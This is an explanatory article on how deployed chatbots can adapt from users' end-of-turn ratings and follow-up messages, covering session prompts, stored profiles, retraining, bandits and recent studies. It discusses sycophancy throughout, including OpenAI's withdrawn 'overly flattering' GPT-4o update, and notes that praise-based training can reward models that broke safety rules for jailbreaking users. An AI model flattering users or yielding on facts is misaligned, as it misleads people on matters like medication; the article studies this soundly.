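# Adapting a deployed chatbot from users' end-of-turn ratings: what it gains and how it can reward sycophancy

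## What is an end-of-turn rating, and where can it act?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from a vast amount of text and produce answers word by word. Most of these chatbots let users judge an answer with a small button. An end-of-turn rating is a thumb, a heart or a choice among a few categories that a user gives to one answer just after reading it. A rating can change later answers in three ways. The chatbot can adapt within a session, which is one continuous conversation with one user. It can also keep a profile of that user, which carries over to later sessions. Neither of these changes the underlying model. Finally, the developer can pool the ratings of many users and retrain the model on them, which changes it for everyone. Evidence about adaptation within a session is mostly not evidence about retraining, and vice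 versa.

Ratings are appealing because they come from the people the chatbot is for and cost little to collect. The risk is that people can like an answer simply because it agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that it described in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* as "overly flattering or agreeable".

### Explicit and implicit feedback

ChatGPT and Claude offer a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Gemini labels the same two buttons "Good response" and "Bad response". Users can then pick a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", or write a comment, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. Meta's chatbot also lets users press and hold an answer to select a heart, called a "Love Reaction". Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these reactions into training data in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

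Some rating prompts cover a whole session instead of a single answer. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes shows users the question "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic handles these ratings differently from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the survey records the rating without the conversation, and Anthropic cannot train its models on the survey responses.

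All of these are explicit feedback, because the user gives them on purpose through a button or form. Implicit feedback is a judgment the developer infers from what the user does or writes next. Han and colleagues mention several possible signals: whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user returns the following day. (They also call the heart "implicit", but users press it on purpose, so it is explicit, like the thumbs.) *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) trains models towards the kind of answer that users tend to point at with the mouse.

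Implicit feedback is much more plentiful than explicit ratings, since few users ever click thumbs up or thumbs down, and asking them too often can annoy them. But it is hard to interpret, because a user who leaves after one answer may have got exactly what they needed or may have given up. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages in two large collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. Training on the content of those messages, as well as on whether they were positive or negative, improved results on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex ones.

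### An accurate answer that earns a thumbs-down

Suppose a user has had a cold for four days and has started taking amoxicillin left over from last winter to get well faster. She asks the chatbot whether that was a good idea. It answers that amoxicillin is an antibiotic, which works against bacteria, but colds are caused by viruses, so the pills will not shorten her cold and may well upset her stomach. It suggests that she talk to a pharmacist. She had hoped to hear that she was being sensible, and she presses thumbs-down. If the chatbot had praised her for acting early and wished her a quick recovery, she might have pressed thumbs-up.

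The second answer is an example of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, by agreeing, praising or giving way, when doing so makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse. If her doctor had prescribed the pills for a bacterial infection, agreeing with her would have been correct, and so not sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) draws the line where going along with the user damages what it calls epistemic integrity. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its test, SycoDrift, which first labels each user claim for validity, stakes and openness so that a grader can tell deserved agreement from undeserved.

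In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace the word "sycophancy" to ancient Greece, where it came to imply calculated insincerity for personal gain. The word is slightly misleading here because a language model can produce sycophantic answers without any such motive, so the definition above concerns only the answer. They also count five ways in which researchers have measured sycophancy, so comparing results requires care. Much of the early work used questions with a right answer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, for example, studied whether five assistants matched users' views, gave way on facts or repeated users' mistakes.

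That approach does not help with a question like "Was I unfair to my sister?" *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) tries to cover such cases. Across three samples totalling 877 people, participants read conversations and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The resulting scale measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Excitement was associated with favourable views of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, while the result for uncritical agreement was ambiguous. If thumbs ratings follow the same pattern, they would discourage obsequiousness but not excitement.

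### Where the thumbs-down can act: the current session

The user's thumbs-down can act soonest in the conversation she is already having. With every request, the model receives a prompt, which is text containing the conversation so far and the developer's standing instructions. After a thumbs-down, the software around the model could add a note to the prompt saying that the user disliked the last answer, or switch a style setting from neutral to warm. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change, so the model is called frozen.

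An adjustment of this kind can take effect in the next answer. It affects one user and is easy to undo, because the software can delete the line or reset the setting, or the user can open a new chat. But the thumb alone is not enough to determine whether the adjustment is good. In the example, a warmer answer would be an improvement if it still explained about viruses, but sycophantic if it left them out.

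ChatGPT already has style settings that work at this speed, but users set them by hand. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, which apply to the current chat and to new ones. A second help page describes a personality setting that applies even to existing conversations, where users can adjust its effect with instructions. Neither page mentions using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to change these settings. When OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, it promised that users would be able to give "real-time feedback to directly influence their interactions", but it didn't specify what form this would take.

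### A stored profile

Many chatbots also keep a profile of the user, with facts and preferences they can use in later sessions. A thumbs-down could add a note to it such as "prefers encouragement to criticism". The note would still affect only this user, but it would outlast the conversation about the cold. When she asks for an opinion on her business plan a month later, the chatbot could soften that answer too because of the note. The model is again frozen, since it receives the profile as text.

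A profile can change within a session or some time after it. The user can undo the change if she notices it, but both noticing and undoing it can be difficult. ChatGPT shows a summary of what it remembers and lets the user correct or delete entries, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may not include everything. Deleting a chat may not delete a memory that came from it. Deletions can take time to have an effect, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

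It is unclear whether any chatbot currently uses thumb ratings in this way. The sources that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's memory include past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps, but not ratings. (Users can mark a remembered source as relevant or not relevant, but this rates the source, not the answer.) Gemini, however, saves users' activity, including feedback, under a setting called Keep Activity. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google may use this activity for personalisation, depending on settings and region. Google does not explain there whether a thumb rating itself affects personalisation.

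### The model's weights

The slowest route, changing the model's weights, has the widest effect. The developer pools the user's thumbs-down with many other people's ratings and uses them to update the weights, usually in two steps.

The first step is to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how users would rate an answer. It is necessary because users have rated only a small part of what the chatbot has written, and training requires a score for answers that nobody has seen yet. Han and colleagues built theirs from a million examples. Each one contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and a label y, which was 1 if the answer had received a heart and 0 if it had not. The reward model outputs a probability p that the answer will get a heart, and training adjusts it to make this quantity small on average:

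loss = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

An answer adds a large loss if it got a heart and p was close to 0, or if it got no heart and p was close to 1. Under this labelling, an answer that annoyed the reader counts the same as one the reader found useful but did not rate.

The second step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot's model repeatedly writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. User ratings are seldom the only source of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with the company's published rules, and stresses that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the chatbot's behaviour. If the reward model has learned to give lower scores to answers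 that tell users they were wrong, and its score carries enough weight, the retrained chatbot will correct people less often, including people who never rated anything and on topics unrelated to colds.

Ratings can also influence the weights even when the model isn't trained on those ratings. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, live experiments that randomly assign users to different versions of the product, and compares the versions on measures that include thumbs ratings. A version that pleases users more is therefore more likely to be released to everyone.

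A rating might take weeks or months to affect the model through training, since OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year. A single rating among a million examples has almost no effect. Only the developer can undo a training update. Restoring the earlier GPT‑4o took OpenAI about 24 hours in April 2025, and such a rollback discards an update's good changes along with the bad. A user can delete a chat to keep Anthropic from training future Claude models on it, but her data stays in training runs already in progress and in models already trained.

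### How a user's rating differs from an annotator's comparison

Developers were training reward models on human judgments before they turned to users' thumbs. The usual source is paid annotators, who follow written guidelines and compare two answers to the same prompt. Han and colleagues trained their helpfulness reward model in this way, with a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B at

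P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

With equal scores the probability is 50%, and with A one point ahead it is about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so if a question tends to put people in a good mood, that raises both scores equally and cancels out. With a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, such effects don't cancel out, because the user normally sees only one answer. Her rating mixes the quality of the answer with the subject, her mood and what she was hoping to hear. The hearts in Meta's data clustered in conversations about things like companionship and personal writing, and users often gave them to say a friendly goodbye.

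The user also decides whether to rate at all, while an annotator rates assigned examples, and the two answer different questions. Google asks trained reviewers to assess whether sampled Gemini answers are low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and to suggest better ones. A user can choose only "good" or "bad" under an answer, and can press "bad" even if she believes the answer is true.

Often a user can't tell whether an answer is right. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) identifies verifiability as one of four barriers that keep users from giving high-quality feedback. The user with the cold could look up antibiotics in a minute, but someone who asks about a contract clause or a drug interaction may not be able to check the answer at all, and can then judge only how it sounds.

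Annotators are still not better judges than users of everything. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' preferences are a stand-in defined by researchers, and that real users have goals and circumstances that no guideline anticipates. That seems right for tone, length and usefulness, but it is much less convincing for accuracy, because a user's goals do not change the facts.

### What the companies say they do with ratings

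The published policies are fairly specific about what happens to the data. The table covers the versions for individual consumers and draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and the two Google pages on Gemini.

| Product | What the company collects with a thumb | Stated use | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The entire conversation | May train models | No period given for feedback |
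| Claude | The entire conversation, with custom styles and preferences | Analysis, research, study of user behaviour, may train models | Up to 5 years, without the user's ID |
| Gemini | The conversation, with uploaded files and content from connected apps | Human review, improvement of products and machine learning | Up to 3 years, disconnected from the account |

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can override a user's choice to keep chats out of training. OpenAI may train on a conversation that a user has rated even if she has opted out. Gemini users who turn Keep Activity off keep their future chats out of training unless they send feedback, in which case Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats. Business customers have different terms, but those have exceptions too. For example, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can allow Anthropic to train on a chat from its commercial products.

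The companies disclose much less about what a rating does. On these pages, they don't say whether a thumbs-down changes the next answer in the same session, how heavily they weigh user ratings against other training signals, or what happens when users dislike a correct answer. Anthropic comes closest to ruling out one of the three routes. It separates feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations, so it is unlikely to build a personal profile from thumbs ratings.

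Google recommends different kinds of feedback for different errors in a newer Gemini feature, which personalises answers using a user's email and photos. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, asks users to press thumbs-down when Gemini draws connections between unrelated parts of their lives. But if Gemini has wrongly concluded from hundreds of photos at a golf course that a user loves golf, Woodward advises the user to tell it so in a sentence.

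## How much can a rating tell the model, compared with words?

A thumb has two settings, so one press carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A choice among five equally likely categories carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If users choose the categories with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information in a rating is

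H = −(p₁ · log₂ p₁ + p₂ · log₂ p₂ + …)

Real ratings carry less than the one-bit maximum. If nine in ten are thumbs-up, H drops to about 0.47 bits, because the developer could have guessed most of them. Users' mistakes also reduce the information. If half of a chatbot's answers are good and users press the wrong button one time in five, each rating carries only about 0.28 bits about whether the answer was good.

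A bigger problem is that neither a thumb nor a category like "bad" shows the model what to change. The thumbs-down from the user with the cold could mean that the answer was too long, unfriendly or simply unwelcome. If she had written "fair enough, but you could be nicer about it", the chatbot could have kept the facts about viruses and changed the tone. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which one reviewer calls an answer redundant but correct, another calls a different answer compact but full of typos, and both comments could end up as a score of 0.8.

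Developers often discard this detail even when they have it. For example, in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model converts each written reaction into a score of 100, 80, 20 or 0, or marks it as unclear, which again limits each reaction to at most 2.3 bits. That can be enough for some purposes. A bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the rewards which to prefer, only has to identify the better option, but repairing a faulty answer takes more information.

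### Fixing an answer within a session

How much more is something Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured directly. Their models are frozen, so the results bear on adaptation within a session and not on retraining. They took 500 difficult prompts, mostly about software, maths and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model that they assumed to be correct. Gemini 3 Flash then planted an error in each answer, once for each of four types:

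- **Reversed cause.** "High inflation forced the central bank to raise rates" becomes a claim that raising rates forced the inflation.
- **Missing detail.** A database command that deletes inactive users loses its condition, and so deletes everyone.
- **Swapped entity.** The answer names the wrong programming library.
- **Reversed logic.** An instruction to install something only if the user is an administrator becomes an instruction to do so only if the user is not.

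Gemini also wrote three short user comments on each error. The most detailed gives the correction ("Other way around, X causes Y"). A vaguer one identifies the problem without correcting it ("I think you mixed up cause and effect"). The last is only "Wrong" or "Nope", the experiment's closest equivalent to a thumbs-down.

A large model (Gemini 3 Flash again) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the faulty answers, with or without a comment. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked each revision against the correct fix.

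| Comment given to the model | Errors fixed, large model | Errors fixed, small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(For the small model, the authors' running text gives 77.9% with the full comment and 42.7% without. The figures in the table match their breakdown by type of error.)

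For both models, a bare "wrong" produced about a third of the improvement that full instructions did. The small model's gain of 10 points is fairly reliable. The large model's gain of 3 points is less so, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried each of the two vaguer comments on only 400 answers. A separate breakdown for the large model used 100 answers per type of error. There, "wrong" raised the share of fixes by about 6 points for three types and lowered it by 5.2 points, or about five answers, for reversed causes.

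These numbers could understate the value of a thumbs-down. Even without a comment, the models had instructions to revise the answer and look for gaps and inaccuracies, which a chatbot doesn't normally do unless somebody complains. If a thumbs-down only triggered that second look, it might still produce most of the 86% as well as the extra 3 points.

They could also overstate it, because nearly every answer in this test was wrong. Human annotators checked 64 of the planted errors and confirmed 92%. The user with the cold, by contrast, pressed thumbs-down on a correct answer. Telling a model that a correct answer is wrong might lead it to introduce an error, and the experiment does not measure how often that would happen. A developer would want to know this before letting a thumbs-down trigger a rewrite.

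Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used 1,000 complaints and corrections from real conversations. A language model filtered out those that reflected only personal taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, and kept about 48%. The large model resolved 89% of the remaining issues with the user's message and 70% without it. The small model resolved 53% with the message and 26% without it.

The results from real conversations deserve less weight than the ones with planted errors. Nobody knew the correct fix in advance, so the automated judge could check only whether the revision did what the user had asked. If a user "corrected" a true statement and the filter missed it, the judge would count giving in as a success. The judge's agreement with human annotators was also weak on real conversations. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24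 on the 63 examples the annotators could assess, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. Users' comments probably help in real conversations too, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

### Retraining on complaints

A comment that helps a model fix one answer may not help it answer other people's questions later. Liu and colleagues, whose mixed results with follow-up messages were discussed earlier, looked at both steps. They collected answers that users had complained about and asked a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, to write two replacements for each, one that took the complaint into account and one based only on the original request. A reward model then compared the two.

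In the LMSYS conversations, the replacement that used the complaint came out ahead only 48% of the time when the reward model also received the complaint, and 19% of the time when it didn't. In WildChat, the figures were 44% and 9%.

Liu and colleagues then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations for each kind of replacement. With the WildChat data, Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, the test with short questions, was 6.38 when the replacements were written from scratch and 6.86 when they used the complaints. On the harder WildBench, using the complaints lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. They suggest this may be because WildBench requests spell out what the user wants, while training on complaints teaches a model to guess at wishes the user never stated.

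They also ran a version much closer to retraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It used only whether the user's message was praise or a complaint, not what the message said, and made praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. Vicuna's score barely changed on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench. Mistral, which started from a much lower level, improved on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it improved clearly only with the WildChat data.

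Part of the trouble may be what people praise. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. In LMSYS they were also of lower quality, and many came from users who tried to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. A thumbs-up in that situation would also reward the model for breaking its rules.

Some of the noise, however, came from the method rather than the users. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find the feedback, and in conversations they had fully labelled by hand, it correctly sorted only 55% of user messages into praise, complaint or neither. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't need to be classified this way, because the system records which button the user pressed.

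### Do automated judges miss the better answer?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain disappointing results like these differently, arguing that the feedback improved the answers but the automated judges didn't detect the improvement.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged pairs of revisions, one written with the user's comment and one without. It saw the conversation but not the comment. For the large model on planted errors, it preferred the revision written without the comment 38% of the time and the one written with it 27% of the time, and called the rest ties, even though the revisions written with comments had fixed more errors.

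A preference like that isn't necessarily a mistake. If both revisions fix the error, the one without the comment may be better in other ways. A narrower comparison therefore included only cases where the revision with the comment fixed the error and the other didn't. The judge should choose the revision with the comment in every such case. It did so in 54.6% of 205 cases for the large model and about 81% of 574 cases for the small one. In the real conversations, the rates were only 34% for the large model and 54% for the small one.

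A strong model seems to miss this partly because an error that is hard to fix without help is also hard to spot. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it picked the right one 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the error itself without a comment, and 72.2% of the time if it had needed one. Style probably matters too, because revisions written without a comment contained a larger share of changes to tone, length and formatting, which the judge appears to favour. When the same kind of judge compared the original answers with the corrupted ones, which differed by little except the error, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time.

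This is convincing for planted errors, since the correct fix is known and the human annotators largely agreed with the check. The lower figures for real conversations are much harder to interpret, because deciding which revision resolved the issue relies on the check that had a kappa of 0.24. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be errors in the check instead. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not have people compare the pairs directly, because a small trial showed that the task was too difficult.

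The argument also explains only some of what Liu and colleagues found. Their reward model rated the complaint-based answers far more favorably once it received the complaint, which fits the idea that judges overlook improvements they have no reason to look for. But those answers still won slightly less than half the time. The argument also doesn't cover the drop on WildBench, which involved new questions that nobody had complained about. A language model scored those answers too, so a preference for polish could have contributed to the drop. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but they tested only frozen models.

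### Turning the next message into a training signal

Liu and colleagues used complaints to write new answers and trained on those. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the user's next message as evidence against particular parts of the old answer. The method, a form of self-distillation, changes the model's weights and needs neither a rating nor a reward model. A model can often improve an answer once the user's reaction is in its prompt, and the method aims to make it answer that way from the start.

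Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they assign a probability to every possible next token. The method uses those probabilities as follows:

1. The model answers a request, and the user sends another message.
2. The software builds a second prompt with the same conversation plus the new message, which it labels as a future message that should guide the answer.
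3. The model doesn't write anything new. It computes how likely each token of its original answer was under the first prompt and under the second.
4. Training makes tokens that became more likely under the second prompt more likely in future, and does the opposite for tokens that became less likely.

The signal for the i-th token is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

A_i = log [ P(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / P(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

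Here x is the conversation up to the request, y_i is the token, y_<i is the part of the answer before it, and o is the user's next message. If the message makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and A_i is 0, so nothing changes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies, "Yes, water is wet," and the user complains that the answer should have been a single word. To use invented numbers, suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 50% to 80% and cuts the probability of following it with a comma from 60% to 3%. The signal is the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, so it is about +0.5 for "YES" and −3.0 for the comma. The model learns to keep the answer and drop the rest of the sentence, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against both.

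The method also handles messages that aren't feedback fairly well. When a user asked for an email to a colleague and then asked what 27 times 4 is, the signal was close to zero for the whole email. But a change of subject sometimes produced a weakly positive signal, as if the user had mildly approved. These observations come from two dozen illustrative exchanges, so they are weak evidence of how often each result occurs.

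The main experiment used about 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset chosen because it contains feedback. Another experiment used a random sample of the same size. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

| Test | Before training | After, conversations with feedback | After, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
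| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained less than 2 points on every test. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard depend on automated judges, which have the weaknesses described above. On IFEval and MMLU-Pro, whose answers a program can check, no model gained more than 1.3 points.

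The same method can adapt a model to one person by changing the weights for that user alone. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual, simple summaries, the adapted Qwen3-4B beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new ones. This is impressive for style, but the test didn't measure accuracy, because the judge was explicitly told to ignore whether answers were factually correct.

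### Words can reward sycophancy too

A model can get more information about what a user wants without getting more information about what is true. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, their method in effect maximises the reward that the user privately assigns to an answer. If a user privately prefers flattery, the method will train the model to flatter, probably faster than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would.

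Suppose the user with the cold had written "I was hoping for some encouragement". With that message in the prompt, cool phrases would become less likely, which is fine. But the sentence explaining that the pills would not help might also become less likely, depending on how the model interprets the request for encouragement. The paper acknowledges that users' messages can reward misleading answers and that the method can't by itself tell good influences from bad ones. It suggests adding principles to the second prompt on how to interpret feedback, but does not test this. Qwen3-8B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, stayed at about 36.5% after training. That is mildly reassuring, although the test doesn't involve a user pushing for a particular answer.

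One remedy is to learn only from some parts of a message. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into separate points and has the model sort them. A point that any good answer to the original request must satisfy, such as a factual correction, changes the model's default behaviour. An optional preference, such as wanting an analogy from cooking, goes to a separate component that decides when to apply it. Everything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem, has no effect. When Qwen3-8B sorted the points in real conversations, only 19% were necessary fixes, while 43% were optional preferences and 38% were of no use for training.

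Li and colleagues also tested the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues on MemoryBench, a set of tasks with simulated feedback. It raised Qwen3-8B's average score only from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered Ministral3-14B's from 49.8 to 48.7. Li and colleagues' own selective method reached 55.9 and 53.2. They had an interest in their method doing better, but the results suggest that the gains from self-distillation depend a lot on the data. The sorting also doesn't protect against a user who is confidently wrong, because the model itself classifies which fixes are necessary.

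### When scores do almost as well

Two other studies compare words with scores in retraining more directly. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), Song, Chen and colleagues let a model attempt a problem, receive a written critique and try again. They then trained it to give the improved answer at the first attempt. On logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, this method reached 80% accuracy, compared with 37% for ordinary reinforcement learning with a score. The gap was much smaller on a standard maths test, at 55% compared with 53%.

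They then replaced the critique with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct or incorrect. This is close to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, except that it is always accurate. Their method did clearly worse with this sentence than with the critique, on both the puzzles and the maths.

Luo and colleagues found no such gap in maths. The same model, GPT-5-nano, supplied both the written comments and the scores used in training. Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 27.0% to 38.7% with training on the comments, and to 38.4% with training on the scores. Scores probably worked as well because reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem. Together, the scores for those attempts can show which approaches work, even though a single score reveals little. A live chatbot rarely has several scores to compare, because a user normally rates a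 single answer to a question and then moves on.

Accuracy also depended on the quality of the comments. In a separate comparison, it fell from 35.3% to 32.8% when Luo and colleagues replaced comments in the style of a professional reviewer with vaguer ones in the style of an ordinary user.

A written comment can give a model far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but both studies used comments written by language models, which are probably more helpful than what real users write. Li and colleagues had another model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated feedback met all their criteria in 97% of tasks, and real users' feedback did so in 50%. The gap barely narrowed when they matched the two sets by type of task.

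## How can a chatbot adapt to ratings within a session?

There is no time to retrain the model within a session, so a rating has to change something other than its weights. It can change the text of the prompt, the style the software specifies, the scores used to choose each next word, or the numbers inside the model while it computes an answer. We assume for now that the user rates every answer, to see what these methods could achieve at best, although in practice most turns go unrated.

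### Writing ratings into the prompt

The simplest approach is to add a note to the prompt after each rating. After ten turns, the prompt would contain ten answers with their ratings, and the model would have to infer what the highly rated ones had in common.

*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach with real people, but over four weeks instead of one session. Each day, participants wrote a few words about their situation, received a message encouraging them to exercise, and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5. The software randomly chose one of five ways to produce the message. In one, a language model wrote it with the person's earlier messages and ratings in the prompt. In another, the only information about the person in the model's prompt was what they had entered that day.

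The version with the history got the highest average rating, 3.89, but it was not significantly better than the version without it. The study had only 54 active participants, and the history covered only about five or six messages, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. A benefit would also have been hard to attribute to the ratings, because the history also contained people's own words. In interviews, people seemed to find a message helpful when it responded to what they had just written.

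Past ratings help a model predict how the same person will rate other things. In *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, product reviews by 200 people and had it guess how many stars each reviewer had given. With no information about the reviewer, its guesses were off by 0.50 stars on average. The error fell to 0.25 when the prompt included 20 of the reviewer's most relevant earlier reviews with their star ratings. With only three reviews, it was 0.29.

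A frozen model can pick up a person's standards from a few rated examples. But predicting a rating is a different task from writing an answer that earns a good one. Also, a new user has no history to search for relevant examples during the first session.

A developer might hope to make up for the missing history with a general recipe, learned from other users, for turning a few ratings into a good description of a new user. Byrne and colleagues tested this idea too, and it did not work. Their method had these steps:

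1. The model follows a written instruction to turn one person's past ratings into a short profile.
2. The software checks how well the profile predicts that person's other ratings.
3. The model sees the mistakes and rewrites the instruction, and the software keeps the version that does best on a separate group of 30 people.
4. The final instruction stays fixed, and the model uses it to write profiles of 200 new people.

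The average error on the star ratings was 0.425 with the learned instruction and 0.400 with the handwritten one it started from. A second task was to sort news articles into the categories a particular person would choose. Accuracy was 76.5% with the learned instruction and 77.5% with the handwritten one. Neither difference was significant.

Byrne and colleagues also repeated the training with scrambled data, building each training profile from someone else's history. This should have made the results much worse if the method had been learning how to adapt to a person. But the error on star ratings was again 0.425, and accuracy on the news task was 74.0%, not significantly lower. If the training improved anything, it seems to have been the general wording of the instruction.

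The experiment suggests keeping a user's rated examples in the prompt as they are. On the star ratings, the raw examples did clearly better than every kind of written profile, probably because a summary like "tends to be generous" doesn't record how generous the user is. But the experiment had only one model and 40 people to learn from, so a recipe learned from many thousands of users might still help.

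### Choosing a style with a bandit

A bandit algorithm uses the ratings to choose among a few style instructions, so the language model doesn't have to interpret them. The developer writes these instructions in advance, such as "answer in two or three sentences" and "explain fully, with examples". The software keeps a tally of the ratings for each style and picks a style before every answer. It has to balance using the style that has done best so far against trying the others, which may have done worse only by chance.

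Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, estimates the probability that the user will like an answer written in each style and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. It represents each estimate and its uncertainty as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Each style starts at Beta(1,1), where every value is equally likely. A thumbs-up adds 1 to that style's α, and a thumbs-down adds 1 to its β. The mean of the curve is α / (α + β).

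Suppose a user has rated seven answers, four brief and three detailed:

| Style | Start | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Now | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Beta(1,1) | 3 | 1 | Beta(4,2) | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
| Detailed | Beta(1,1) | 1 | 2 | Beta(2,3) | 2/5 = 0.40 |

To choose the next style, the software draws one random number from each curve and uses the style with the higher number. If it draws 0.71 for brief and 0.35 for detailed, the next answer will be brief. If it draws 0.48 for brief and 0.62 for detailed, the next answer will be detailed, even though brief has the better record.

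Brief wins this draw 83% of the time, which is also the probability, given the ratings so far, that the user prefers brief answers. The software will therefore try a detailed answer about one time in six. If she gives that answer a thumbs-up, detailed moves to Beta(3,3) and the probability for brief drops to 74%. If she gives it a thumbs-down, detailed moves to Beta(2,4) and the probability for brief rises to 90%. The software experiments less as evidence accumulates.

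Seven ratings still leave a lot of doubt. The central 95% of the curve runs from 0.28 to 0.95 for brief and from 0.07 to 0.81 for detailed. The calculation also assumes that the user's taste stays the same and that her ratings are about style. If she disliked two of the detailed answers because they contained bad news, the software would wrongly count those ratings as evidence that she dislikes detail.

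A bandit needs more ratings when it has more styles to choose from. Hofer and colleagues, who also tested a bandit, limited it to four ways of motivating people, such as stressing the benefits of exercise or the costs of inactivity, because each extra option would have needed considerably more data. Their bandit used Thompson sampling and pooled the ratings of all participants. It chose the approach, and a language model wrote the message. The bandit kept trying all four approaches, while the language model relied heavily on one when it made the choice itself. Even so, people found the messages no more helpful when the bandit chose the approach than when the language model did.

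Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, put a bandit algorithm in a small talking robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. The algorithm chose between six styles, combining slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers, and updated its tallies after each encounter. One version counted a visitor's satisfaction score of 6 or 7 out of 7 as a success. Visitors tended to give high scores, so with a lower threshold nearly every encounter would have counted. A second version counted conversations that ended with a goodbye or thanks, and a third counted those that lasted at least two turns.

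Each of the three versions ran for 480 interactions, and they ended up favouring different styles, so a robot that learns from satisfaction behaves differently from one that learns to keep people talking. It is unclear how much the bandit improved on choosing styles at random, because Song and colleagues collected the random-choice data mostly on holidays and the bandit data mostly on weekdays. The robot adapted to visitors in general, not to one person during a conversation.

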